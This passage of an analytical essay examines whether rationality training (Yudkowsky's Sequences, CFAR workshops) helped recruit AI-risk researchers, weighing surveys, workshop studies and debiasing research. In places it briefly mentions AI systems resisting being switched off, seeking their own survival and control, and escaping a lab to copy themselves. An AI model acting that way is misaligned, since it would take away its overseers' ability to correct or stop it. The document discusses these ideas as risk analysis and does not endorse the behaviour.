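That correction takes a few sentences and no probability theory, and some people do not need it. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of a list of statements about AI he denied, Caplan (2016) readily agreed with the point of the parable, that AIs are not "automatically nice". He found the neighbouring statements too full of jargon to know whether he agreed with them. He remained a sceptic for other reasons, and soon afterwards bet Yudkowsky that humanity would survive until 2030.

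Yudkowsky also wrote against treating a confusing question as a mysterious thing. In *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, his example is vitalism, the theory that living matter moves because it contains a vital force. Someone who explains a moving hand in this way feels that they have learned something, but still cannot predict whether the hand will give off heat or absorb it. He lists four signs of such an answer:

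- It satisfies curiosity without helping anyone to predict anything.
- It has no working parts.
- The people who offer it are proud of how little anyone understands.
- The thing is as mysterious afterwards as it was before.

In *The Futility of Emergence*, Yudkowsky applied the list to people who say that intelligence is "an emergent phenomenon". A reader who accepts this might infer that intelligence will appear by itself once a machine is complicated enough, that nobody can know beforehand what it will be like, and that preparing for it is therefore pointless. Yudkowsky's remedy is to cross out "emergent" and see what the reader can still predict from the sentence. If the answer is nothing, the reader has learned only that they do not understand intelligence, and their own ignorance is no reason to think that research will fail.

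Commenters found weaknesses in both essays. One pointed out that vitalism did predict that chemistry alone could not produce the substances of living bodies, and that the synthesis of urea proved this wrong. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Is Emergence Magic?* complained that Yudkowsky had argued against people who used the word "emergence" confusedly and ignored the idea's leading defenders. A larger problem appeared later, when companies made AI far more capable by training larger networks on more data, and the networks acquired abilities that nobody had designed or could explain in detail. Expecting intelligence to emerge from a big enough system turned out to be a good bet, even though it was a bad explanation. Readers who had learned from Yudkowsky to expect AI only from people who understood intelligence were worse prepared for this than people who had never read him.

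### Reasons to distrust the training

The biases in Yudkowsky's chapter can also make a disaster look more likely than it is. In the study of causes of death, people overestimated how common rare ones were, and their errors closely followed what newspapers reported. Just as adding an invasion of Poland made a diplomatic crisis seem more probable, each new detail may make a story about an AI that escapes from a laboratory, copies itself and builds a factory seem more plausible than it should. Yudkowsky himself warned that in forecasting every added detail is "an extra burden", and he complained about journalists who cite the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. Availability therefore works in both directions for AI, since people's lack of experience with extinction can make it seem less likely, while films that almost everyone has seen can make it seem more likely.

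Yudkowsky's argument that extinction can happen in many ways applies to extinction from all causes together, but a particular argument about AI may need several things to be true at once. For instance, it may require that very capable systems are possible, that some of them will have harmful goals, and that people will fail to stop them. Seven independent steps that are each 90% likely will all hold only 48% of the time. Defenders answer that each step can come about in several ways, and that a system with harmful goals has many possible routes to causing harm. Which of these considerations matters more depends on facts about AI, not psychology. Yudkowsky himself advised refuting an opponent's factual errors first, because "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?"

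Scope neglect and overconfidence also do not favour either side of the argument about probability. Scope neglect affects how much people care about a disaster of a given size, so correcting it makes them care more about a small chance of extinction without making extinction more likely. Overconfidence can affect an expert who rules out a catastrophe as easily as a campaigner who is sure one is coming.

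People who spend months with one author's essays may come to agree with him without understanding the subject better. They learn his examples and vocabulary, and absorb his sense of which objections are foolish. In 2011 Yudkowsky said that if he could teach only one idea, it would be the difference between rationality and rationalization. He imagined two boxes, one containing a diamond, and a salesman hired by the owner of one of the boxes. The salesman first writes at the bottom of a page that the diamond is in his client's box, then fills the lines above with every argument he can find. His arguments may all be true, but they cannot change where the diamond is. By this standard, readers of the Sequences should have been a little wary, because Yudkowsky had reached his conclusion about AI before he wrote the essays and hoped to recruit some of his readers.

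In *What I Think, If Not Why*, written during his 2008 dispute with the economist Robin Hanson over how AI would develop, Yudkowsky asked readers to compare how "lawful" intelligence had seemed before they read the blog with how it seemed now, and to "extrapolate outward from that". This is weak evidence, because a persuasive writer with a false theory could also change readers' views. Yudkowsky had described a study of political arguments in which the better-informed participants were more biased, because they knew more that they could use against conclusions they disliked. He feared that his chapter might affect its readers in the same way.

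However, not everyone who read the essays came to agree with them. Hanson read Yudkowsky closely for years and still rejected the idea that one AI system would suddenly leap ahead of the rest of the world. Other long-standing LessWrong readers also remained unconvinced. Their disagreement does not show that the readers who agreed had understood the arguments.

### People who came to the worry by other routes

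If many people took AI risk seriously without reading the Sequences, the essays cannot have been necessary. An early test is Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which made the case in a single, fairly demanding book. Elon Musk recommended it that summer, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Bill Gates recommended it the following year. Neither had first worked through hundreds of essays on how to think. Bostrom explains directly that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, and that systems with very different goals may all seek resources and resist being switched off. Readers apparently did not need general training in reasoning to follow him.

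The book was not independent of the Institute, however. Bostrom had known Yudkowsky for years, had co-edited the collection that contained the biases chapter, and drew on Yudkowsky's work. His readers therefore received some of the ideas Yudkowsky had helped develop, without taking his course in rationality. The well-known readers who were persuaded are also a poor sample, because nobody counted those who were not.

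Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are stronger cases. Both had spent decades developing the neural networks behind modern AI, and both began to warn the public in 2023. Hinton left Google that May so he could speak freely. He said he had thought AI more intelligent than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Bengio, surprised by ChatGPT's abilities, had signed an open letter in March calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Both were responding mainly to evidence about AI, which they were unusually well placed to judge.

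Yet the argument had been available to both men for years before 2023, and their expertise had not led them to act on it. Bengio later wrote that it was hard to accept that his life's work might prove harmful, which is much the kind of resistance Yudkowsky had warned of. Unusual reasoning was arguably necessary in 2008, when people had to follow an argument about machines that did not exist, and became less necessary once people could use such machines on their phones. On this view, the premise was closer to true when the Institute adopted the strategy than when its first students were ready to work.

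In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A 5% chance of such an outcome is large, and it seems unlikely that most of these researchers had trained on LessWrong.

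Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought many of the questions came from the viewpoint of people who already feared the worst. The organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that four versions of the question produced similar answers, with a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. The exact wording therefore mattered little, but this does not fully answer Dietterich's objection, since all four versions raise the subject of extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* summarises a survey in which researchers described their worries in their own words, and existential risk did not reach the top ten. Many researchers evidently give the danger a noticeable probability when asked, but worry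 about other things from day to day.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found a similar mix of views among 111 AI experts. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

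Field's survey also provides some evidence on whether people doubt AI risk because they don't understand it. Only 21% of the experts knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. (This is the idea that AI systems with different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival.) Those who knew it better were somewhat less likely to think the risks overstated, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because worried people have more reason to read about AI safety. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, who would be both familiar and worried. And 51% of the experts expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, so many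 accepted the idea without knowing the term well.

Each participant also read a short passage, usually a warning about AI or other technology. Their views moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Supporters of the indirect strategy might say that five minutes' reading cannot replace a long course. But the experts may equally have understood the warnings and found them weak. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, so his percentages are rough.

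Members of the public can be much more worried about AI than researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience gave an average of 50.5% in answer to a slightly changed version of the AI Impacts question. People who attend such an event are hardly typical of the public. Still, 59 people at a summit for specialists in existential risk in February 2026 gave a median of only 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause. The Harvard audience probably didn't understand the subject better than the specialists, so a high estimate is a poor measure of how well someone understands AI risk.

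### Being worried and knowing what to do

A defender of the premise can therefore reply that worrying about AI is easier than understanding the technical problem. In October 2013 the Institute told Open Philanthropy that it was trying to gather researchers more than people who would influence others. One of its staff compared the problem to autopilot software. Engineers who need guarantees about what such software will do must choose a different design from the start, whereas people in a hurry to build a very capable AI will probably use whatever design works first. Someone can be very frightened of AI without realizing that safety may require a different design from the start.

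The actions of people worried about AI give the reply some support. Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015, partly because he feared what others might build, and people who share his fear still disagree about whether this reduced the danger. In 2025 Hinton proposed giving AI systems something like a mother's instinct to protect her child, but admitted that he did not know how to do it. Yudkowsky's essay on ghosts deals with this gap between naming a desirable quality and building it. Bengio, however, became worried by watching AI progress and drew on a lifetime of technical research to design a response. He founded a laboratory to develop AI that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

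The reply also narrows the premise, which Yudkowsky had applied even to supporters and bystanders in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*. If people can become worried without training and need it only to work on solutions, there is less reason to teach a broad public and more reason to teach a few likely researchers. Even those researchers would need more than general reasoning. In his chapter on biases, Yudkowsky doubted that a scholar of human error who could not read physics equations could check the work of physicists, and he wanted one person to have both kinds of knowledge.

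Testing whether the training helps with solutions would require measuring that ability separately from worry, which opinion surveys do not do. A researcher could recruit people who already take AI risk seriously, some of whom came to it through the Sequences and others through Bostrom's book, the news or their own work on AI. The researcher would match them for mathematical ability and technical experience, then give them all the same proposals for making AI safe, in which specialists had hidden serious mistakes. If the readers of the Sequences found more of the mistakes, that would support the reply, although they might already have been better at this before reading them. The test should also include bad arguments that AI is dangerous, with flaws as serious as those in the bad arguments that it is safe. People who understand the subject should catch the flaws in both, while people who have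 only learned to agree with Yudkowsky will tend to miss those in the arguments for danger.

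## Can general reasoning be taught?

By 2009 Yudkowsky had written hundreds of essays on how to think, and some of LessWrong's most enthusiastic readers were beginning to doubt that reading them made anyone much better at thinking. If these readers were right, the essays might still attract people who already reasoned well, but the Institute could not count on the essays to produce more such people.

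### Doubts about learning from essays

In *Extreme Rationality* (2009), Scott Alexander, later one of the community's best-known bloggers, used "x-rationality" to mean whatever Overcoming Bias and LessWrong teach beyond the good sense of an intelligent person who knows some science. He had gained much mental clarity from it but could think of almost no practical benefit. Another member had recently asked readers to list what x-rationality had done for them, and only a handful answered. Alexander suspected that even those answers overstated the benefit, since people who have spent months on a subject want to believe it helped.

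Alexander's main explanation was weakness of will. He thought most people run out of willpower long before they run out of good ideas about what to do. He also thought that most people already reason well enough about their own affairs. Much skilled thinking does not use theory, and a pool player does not get better by studying calculus. He guessed that the correlation between x-rationality and success was closer to 0.1 than to 1. At 0.1, differences in x-rationality would account for 1% of the variation in success.

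That figure was only a guess, although he did try a small experiment on himself. For a few days he noted every conscious decision, whether x-rationality might have changed it, and whether he did what he had decided. He made fewer conscious decisions than he had expected, x-rationality hardly ever affected them, and he often failed to follow through. One commenter replied that people make plenty of foolish decisions that take little willpower to avoid, such as training for years for a better-paid job without looking up what it pays. That is true, but ordinary good sense would be enough to catch that mistake.

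Alexander did not count philosophy or the satisfaction of understanding things as practical benefits. Following an argument about machines that do not yet exist is closer to these pursuits than to getting rich, so the essays could have helped people see the case for AI risk even if his complaint is right. But he did count scientific discovery as a practical benefit, and the Institute needed people who could make discoveries.

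A year later, in *Self-Improvement or Shiny Distraction* (2010), Patri Friedman, an activist best known for promoting floating cities, accused LessWrong of doing harm. He argued that the hard part of achieving one's goals is staying focused on the task that matters when something more enjoyable is available. In his view, people who read a blog full of clever posts are practising being distracted, but they feel they are training themselves because the posts are about rationality. He did not object to HPMOR, because people who read fan fiction know they are taking time off.

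Friedman contrasted this with deliberate practice, the effortful and often dull training that psychologists associate with expertise. He wanted groups that met in person under professional teachers and felt more like a gym than a bar. He acknowledged that he had little evidence. He was also concerned with instrumental rationality, and he thought LessWrong's philosophy was useful in small doses for choosing goals, including for understanding existential risk. A student who reads LessWrong to avoid writing an essay may therefore still learn about AI risk, but the habit is poor preparation for several years of research.

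### Inside a CFAR workshop

CFAR supplied most of what Friedman had asked for. From 2012 to 2020 it charged $3,900 for a workshop that usually lasted four days. Participants lived with the instructors in a large house, usually in shared rooms, and practised each technique in pairs on problems from their own lives. Their average age was about 27 at the workshops of 2014 and early 2015.

The workshops CFAR resumed in 2025 are similar. Anna Salamon's *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025) describes four and a half days for about 25 people, with five instructors. The price is $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income, including food and lodging. (The old $3,900 would be about $5,500 in 2025 money.) Participants who decide two weeks after getting home that the workshop was not worth it can ask for a refund.

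In CFAR's goal factoring class, participants list everything they get from an activity and look for better ways to get each thing. A resolve cycle is five timed minutes of actually trying to solve a problem. For a Hamming question, participants ask themselves what the most important problem in their life is and why they are not working on it. In double crux, two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. The instructors invented goal factoring and double crux, took some of the other material from academic psychology, and adapted some from other traditions, according to CFAR's announcement *Applications are open for CFAR workshops in Prague this fall*.

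Two of the standard techniques work well together. A trigger-action plan ties a new behaviour to an event that happens anyway. The "inner simulator" is CFAR's name for a person's gut sense of what will happen. Suppose a man with a hurt knee keeps forgetting the exercises his physiotherapist gave him.

1. He replaces "look after my knee" with something he could see himself doing, which is ten leg raises every morning.
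2. He picks a trigger that he cannot miss, the click of the kettle when it boils.
3. He picks a first movement so small that he will not argue with himself about it. He will put one hand on the kitchen counter.
4. He imagines the click and the hand on the counter several times over, or goes to the kitchen and rehearses.
5. He imagines that a month has passed and he has done the exercises twice. He notices that this would not surprise him at all.
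6. He asks himself what went wrong, and the answer comes at once. On workdays he gets up late and buys coffee at the station, so the kettle never boils.
7. He moves the trigger to putting down his toothbrush, then imagines failing again. He stops revising the plan when failure would surprise him.

The first half of this has good support. Psychologists call such plans implementation intentions. In a 2006 review of 94 tests, Gollwitzer and Sheeran found that the plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by about 0.65 standard deviations on average. The second half teaches a little about belief, because the man discovers that he never expected his own plan to work. But the technique mostly helps people do what they have already decided to do, so it answers Alexander's point about willpower better than it meets the Institute's need for people who could judge an unfamiliar argument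 about AI.

### Participants a year later

CFAR's main study of its own results followed people who attended its workshops between February 2014 and April 2015. *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys) reports that 196 people completed a survey about a week before their workshop and 135 of them answered again about a year later. The study had no control group. Keys judged it too expensive to create a randomized one, which would have required finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year.

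The effect size d expresses the change as a number of standard deviations. At d = 0.3, the average participant after the workshop would score higher than about 62% of participants did before it.

| Outcome a year later | d | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work, study or career | 0.36 | Yes |
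| Rate of finding techniques that work | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Reasoning puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Satisfaction with friendships and social life | 0.11 | No |
| Openness to ideas | 0.06 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

Of the 24 outcomes in Keys's summary, 13 improved significantly, when chance alone would produce about one. But nearly every measure was a self-report, so participants may have changed only in how they described their lives, and they could easily see which answer was better. Keys thought this most worrying where the workshop had taught people what to say. His examples were planning for obstacles and having helpful emotions, and the questions on those subjects produced the two largest effects in the table.

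Some of the improvement may also have come from being a year older. Satisfaction with romantic life rose mainly because the share of participants with a partner grew from 58% to 67%, and people in their twenties often find partners without a workshop. Keys argued against gradual growth as the general explanation, because participants who answered after a longer gap had improved no more than those who answered sooner. But people who sign up when they feel stuck, and recover within a few months, would produce the same pattern. Keys asked five CFAR staff whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point, and their answers averaged very slightly on the high side, which is weak evidence against this explanation.

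The missing replies probably matter less. For the last two workshops, CFAR pressed people until 88% had answered, and their average improvement was the same as in the full sample.

The results on reasoning itself are thin. Keys included tests of anchoring (whether an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it), calibration (whether people are right as often as they expect to be) and framing (whether the form of a question changes people's answers). Participants showed no significant bias on any of the three even before the workshop, so the tests could not detect an improvement. The remaining test was a puzzle in which Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she is not,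 Jack is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell, because they do not know whether Anne is married.

Keys gave the puzzle to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, so that nobody saw it twice. With about 60 people in each group, 34% of those asked before the workshop got it right, compared with 43% of those asked afterwards. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take roughly 450 people in each group, so the result is compatible with a useful improvement in reasoning and with none. People's "epistemics", meaning how well they form beliefs, mattered most for the indirect strategy. Keys wrote that they were not a focus of the study, although CFAR hoped to improve them.

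CFAR had also run a small randomised trial in 2012, admitting some applicants at random and surveying both groups about a year later. Self-efficacy (the sense that one can solve one's problems) and emotional stability both rose significantly among those who attended. Keys warned that a small sample with many outcomes can easily produce false positives, so he was glad to find both effects again in the later study. These are probably CFAR's best-supported results, but the effect sizes in the later study were only 0.16 and 0.13. CFAR also tried to score the 2012 participants' epistemic rationality from interviews, but dropped the measure because the scores were unreliable.

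One of Keys's null results bears on whether CFAR trained people or attracted them. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong readers, workshop alumni scored higher than other readers on "growth mindset", the belief that one can change in important ways. Keys's later study found no significant rise in growth mindset after a workshop, and its participants scored above the earlier alumni before they arrived. From the 2013 survey alone, someone might well have credited the workshop with a belief that had made people want to attend.

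### Debiasing games and forecasting tournaments

Psychologists outside CFAR have run larger experiments that measure reasoning more directly. Early attempts to train people out of biases mostly disappointed. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon, Scopelliti and colleagues, 2015) reported more success with a single session. Some participants watched a training video. Others played a computer game in which they made judgements while investigating a mystery, then learned which biases those judgements showed. The biases included anchoring, confirmation bias (looking for evidence that supports what one already believes) and the bias blind spot (noticing other people's biases but not one's own).

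The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two or more months later. The videos reduced it by about 19% both times. Practice with personal feedback therefore worked better than instruction, much as Friedman would have predicted, though the videos did better than his argument suggests. However, the tests covered the same biases that the training had just described, and participants may have recognised what the researchers were looking for.

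Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether people apply training on confirmation bias when nothing prompts them to use it. Business students received the training and, at another point in the course, worked on a case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Nobody told them the two were connected. Students whose timetable put the training first were less likely to choose the worse option, which matched their initial hunch. This is good evidence that a lesson can carry over into a realistic decision without a prompt, although the case still called for the particular correction the students had learned.

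The Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, provides a tougher test. It competed from 2011 to 2015 in forecasting tournaments run by an American intelligence research agency. Volunteers estimated the chances of hundreds of political and economic events, and the team randomly assigned some volunteers to a training module lasting less than an hour. The module taught methods familiar to readers of the Sequences, such as starting from how often similar events have happened and adjusting when news arrives.

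The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and what happened. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not, so lower is better. Chang, Chen, Mellers and colleagues (2016) found that training improved scores by between 6% and 11% in each of the four years. A forecaster averaging 0.20 would improve to about 0.18 or 0.19. The gain was small, but it came from an hour of training, lasted for months and extended to subjects the module had not covered. This result is probably the best single piece of evidence for the Institute's belief that people can learn to reason better in general.

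The tournaments also showed how much a recruiter can gain by selection. Each year the team picked the best 2% of its forecasters and put them in teams together, and these "superforecasters" kept beating the others by far more than an hour's training could explain. Teamwork and motivation contributed, so selection doesn't account for the whole gap. But an organisation that wanted a few excellent forecasters would have done better to test several thousand volunteers and keep the best than to train the first few who volunteered.

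Forecasters also learned within months whether they had been right. People thinking about AI risk in 2010 could expect to wait decades to find out, so they might make the same mistake for years without knowing it.

### Whether a skill carries over

Psychologists use the term "transfer" for applying a skill outside the setting where it was learned. They have been finding less transfer than teachers hope for since at least 1901, when Thorndike and Woodworth reported that practice at judging the areas of some shapes helped only a little with other shapes. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reviewed studies of chess, music and memory training. The training had small benefits for other abilities, and almost no benefit when the comparison group had spent the time on another engaging activity.

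In one of the best-known experiments on transfer, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave people a medical puzzle. A doctor must destroy a tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to kill it will also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about a tenth of people find this solution unaided. Other participants first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by splitting his army and sending small groups along different roads. In this and later versions of the experiment, about three in ten of those who read the story solved the puzzle without a hint, and about three quarters solved it when told that the story might help.

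So most people had learned the idea and could apply it but did not notice that it was relevant. A commenter foresaw this problem in Yudkowsky's imagined course on reasoning that never mentions religion. The problem also makes cause neutrality harder, since a teacher who hints that a lesson applies to AI has begun to steer students toward it.

Research on statistical reasoning is more encouraging, because the rules are already abstract. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) found that a short lesson on the law of large numbers, which implies that small samples mislead more often than big ones, improved people's thinking about everyday problems. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) tested American graduate students on similar problems. Two years of psychology improved their answers greatly and two years of medicine somewhat, while law and chemistry students hardly changed. All these students were clever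 and worked hard, but the psychology students had spent two years applying statistics to untidy questions about people, which chemists rarely have to do.

General reasoning therefore seems teachable within limits. Short training produces small improvements, and long practice on varied problems can produce larger ones. The Sequences are closer to long, varied practice than Friedman allowed, since Yudkowsky applies the same few rules to physics, evolution, religion and AI. But readers mostly follow his worked examples instead of solving problems themselves.

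### If rationality predicts little

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (May 2012), Karnofsky questioned whether the Institute had anything special to teach. Its supporters had pointed him to the Sequences as proof of unusual rationality. He had read and enjoyed most of them and disagreed with very little, but he would not have disagreed with much in them before reading them either. A writer can produce enjoyable and accurate essays on what makes a good basketball player without being able to play. Karnofsky wanted to see achievements such as successful companies, major prizes or clear innovations, and he thought the Institute's staff had too few.

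The comparison needs adjusting to work as an objection to the teaching, because plenty of good coaches were mediocre players, and coaches should be judged by whether their players improve. Karnofsky came close to this point when he added that if the Institute's real work was promoting rationality, it had even more reason to test whether its views came from superior rationality, and he could see no such tests. He also thought the belief in its superior rationality was doing damage, because people who think they reason better than everyone else can attribute a critic's disagreement to poor reasoning instead of improving their own arguments.

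Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, answered in July in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). He wrote that rationality, as cognitive scientists define it, does predict success in life, but only weakly, at least "at the levels of human rationality we are capable of training today". He named inheriting a billion dollars and being born with a strong work ethic as more reliable routes to success. He thought the staff were more rational than most people but admitted that he and they had often overestimated themselves. He had told colleagues that one reason to launch CFAR was that the Institute needed to improve its own rationality.

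Muehlhauser relied on the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who argues that intelligence tests miss much of what makes people rational. *Notes on What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2016), a blogger's summary of this research, describes a representative sample of Americans in which people with higher scores on a test of rationality had fewer arrests and evictions. This supports the weak link, but it does not show that raising someone's score would make arrest or eviction less likely, since people who reason well may differ from others in many ways.

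The reply defends the staff but weakens the case for the strategy. If training raises a person's rationality by 0.3 standard deviations, and Alexander's correlation of 0.1 reflects a real effect of rationality on success, the person's expected success rises by 0.03 standard deviations, which is too little to notice. Success in research also depends heavily on talent, persistence and luck. If trainable rationality does so little for people's careers in general, the Institute needed a specific reason to expect more from it in AI safety.

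Rationality training had a narrower purpose in this strategy than making people successful. Success has many causes, but recognising a sound argument may depend mainly on how well one reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that only people at least two standard deviations above average in reasoning will see the case for AI risk. They make up 2.3% of a normally distributed population. If training raises everyone by 0.3 standard deviations, 4.5% will pass that threshold. An average improvement too small for most students to notice could therefore nearly double the number of potential recruits.

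Despite Muehlhauser's concession, the strategy could still work, but only if there is something like a threshold and the training improves the kind of reasoning needed to pass it. Many people came to worry about AI without any training, which is evidence against a high threshold. CFAR's own study provides little evidence that the training improves the necessary reasoning, because the gains it found were mostly in satisfaction, confidence and project management.

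### What the teachers concluded

Yudkowsky wrote in the preface to the essays' 2015 book edition that his biggest mistake was failing to realise that the hard part of learning this way of thinking is working out how to practise it. As a result, he had explained the theory but left readers to work out the practice themselves. His second mistake was using large, abstract problems as examples when he could have helped people with their everyday lives. He also thought he had written too much about rational belief and too little about rational action, organised the material badly, and been too ready to mock ideas he thought stupid. He looked to CFAR to put more emphasis on practice.

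The first of these admissions is close to Friedman's 2010 complaint. Yudkowsky did not say that the essays had failed to recruit anyone, and the admission does not imply it. But the quick undergraduate introduction he had imagined in 2009 now seemed to him the easy part.

By then CFAR had spent three years on the practice. In *Comment reply* (2022), Salamon tried to explain why it had made less progress than she had hoped towards an art of rationality that helps with hard problems such as AI risk. She called her explanation guesswork and spoke only for herself. In her account, CFAR had mostly kept or dropped a class based on how useful staff thought it was, how much students liked it and whether it seemed to change them. It had seldom checked whether the class helped anyone make lasting progress on a problem outside the classroom. Such checks are slow and often disappointing, so instructors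 who skip them can develop more material and win more admirers.

Yudkowsky had warned of this in 2009, when he proposed that anyone who teaches rationality should also have a serious occupation in which they have achieved something. Alexander wrote *Extreme Rationality* partly to object, arguing that if rationality has so little to do with success, a good teacher of it need not be successful. Success is a poor test of a teacher, as Alexander argued, but Yudkowsky was right to want an outside test. Without one, CFAR's instructors could judge their teaching only by their students' enthusiasm.

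Salamon had expected the participants' own goals to provide the missing discipline. But many of them wanted to do well in a career, speak better in public or get on with a particular person, and people can often feel they are making progress on such goals by getting better at persuading others, or themselves. She had also expected that caring about AI risk would keep CFAR honest, but nobody could tell within a useful time whether a technique was making AI safer. She could, however, quickly see whether it moved people towards careers in AI safety.

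Salamon's example is her own technique, internal double crux, in which a person holds a conversation between what they believe in the abstract and what they feel in their gut. She based it partly on how mathematicians read a proof, going back and forth until a theorem they have accepted also looks obvious. CFAR used a 90-minute version about AI risk at workshops for computer scientists and future researchers. Salamon admits she gave it a prominent place largely because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously. She later came to think it often helped people talk themselves into what they already wanted to believe. One man who had burnt out on AI safety work used it to settle his doubts about going back, went back, and burnt out again about a year later.

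She does describe some better cases, from programmes CFAR ran to support MIRI's research, where instructors could sometimes see whether a technique helped someone with an actual problem. That is how they found that Focusing, which means attending to a vague feeling until one can say what it is about, was useful in research. This fits the experiments on forecasting and debiasing, where people improved by practising on problems and finding out the answers.

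CFAR held few workshops after 2020 and none of its standard ones between 2022 and November 2025, when it began a pilot programme for a new style of workshop. In *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), Salamon estimates that about 1,900 people had attended its longer programmes. About two thirds of the new workshop is the old curriculum. The rest is meant to let participants judge what works for them, because she now thinks the earlier staff claimed more authority than they had earned and tried too hard to do something to participants. All the instructors now work part-time, so that their income no longer depends on CFAR's survival. Salamon says that CFAR has not verified most of its material in randomised trials.

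Salamon puts friendship first among the best signs from the workshops. Many participants had told her that they made friends there for the first time since college. *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* (2026), by a participant in one of the new workshops, estimates that a local group could get perhaps 20% of the value from the written materials, because it would lack the emotional connection of a retreat. Yet Keys had found no significant change in participants' satisfaction with their social lives, or in how many people they could turn to. Perhaps a few people gained a great deal, but too few to shift the average. Or perhaps participants remember the warmth of the weekend more vividly than the year that followed, in which case their accounts of what they learned there may also be too favorable.

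When CFAR announced in 2025 that it was starting again, Duncan Sabien, a former instructor who worked there from 2015 to 2019 and wrote its handbook, replied that he would strongly discourage friends and family from going. He said that some staff had put their own purposes ahead of participants' interests, and that retreats which unsettle people's habits of thought leave them vulnerable to this. He gave few details, and thought that at least 95% of participants had had no such problem. CFAR advises people with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away or talk to a psychiatrist first.

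CFAR missed its fundraising goal that winter but held a second pilot workshop near Austin in January 2026. In June, *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* announced another for that autumn in the San Francisco Bay Area. When Salamon relaunched the workshops, she had listed some problems she had not solved and asked readers for help. One was how to give people who are changing their habits of thought enough contact with the physical world to notice bad changes. Another was what data CFAR should collect to learn what effect it was having.

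## Do trained reasoners choose to work on AI risk?

A course can succeed at teaching reasoning even if all its students go into medicine or finance. Yudkowsky accepted that some students would choose other work, but the strategy needed a fair number to choose AI risk. Many LessWrong readers and CFAR participants did choose to work on it, but this doesn't show that the teaching influenced them, because the same outcome would be expected if it had no effect.

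### Training, selection and group influence

The strategy assumes that training leads people to work on AI risk because they learn to weigh evidence and take large numbers seriously, use these skills to examine the case about AI, and find it sound.

Selection could explain why trained reasoners work on AI risk, even if the training changed no one's mind. People who read hundreds of essays on probability, evolution and artificial minds for pleasure may have been inclined to worry about AI before they started reading.

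The group, rather than the training, may have led people to work on AI risk. They may have joined for the company, found that the members they most admired thought AI the most important problem, and come to agree, as people do in churches and political parties. CFAR counted on some influence of this kind. Its staff spoke in 2014 at a conference on effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. One listener recalled that the staff looked for people with some mixture of rationality, altruism and competence, and hoped they would pick up these qualities from one another at workshops.

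All three influences could act on the same person, but they lead to different predictions.

| | Training | Selection | Group influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | No more worried about AI than similar people | Already more worried | No more worried than similar people |
| Views change with | Better reasoning | Nothing much | Time spent among members |
| Good reasoners outside the community | Unusually worried | No more worried than similar people | No more worried than similar people |
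| People who leave | Stay worried | Stay worried | Gradually worry less |
| The same course in a group with another favourite cause | Students still turn to AI | Depends on who enrols | Students turn to the other cause |

The best way to test whether reasoning skill leads people to work on AI risk is to study good reasoners outside the rationality community, because they have the skill without the community's social influence. But better reasoning should lead people to this work only if the argument for AI risk is sound, so a disappointing result wouldn't show whether the teaching or the argument was at fault.

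### What LessWrong's readers feared

Scott Alexander surveyed LessWrong's readers five times between 2009 and 2014. In the later surveys, he asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. One of the options was "Unfriendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are bad for humanity.

| Survey | Responses | Named unfriendly AI | Named an engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
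| 2011 | 1,090 | 180 (16.5%) | 194 (17.8%) |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 160 (13.5%) | 272 (23%) |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 244 (16.2%) | 310 (20.6%) |

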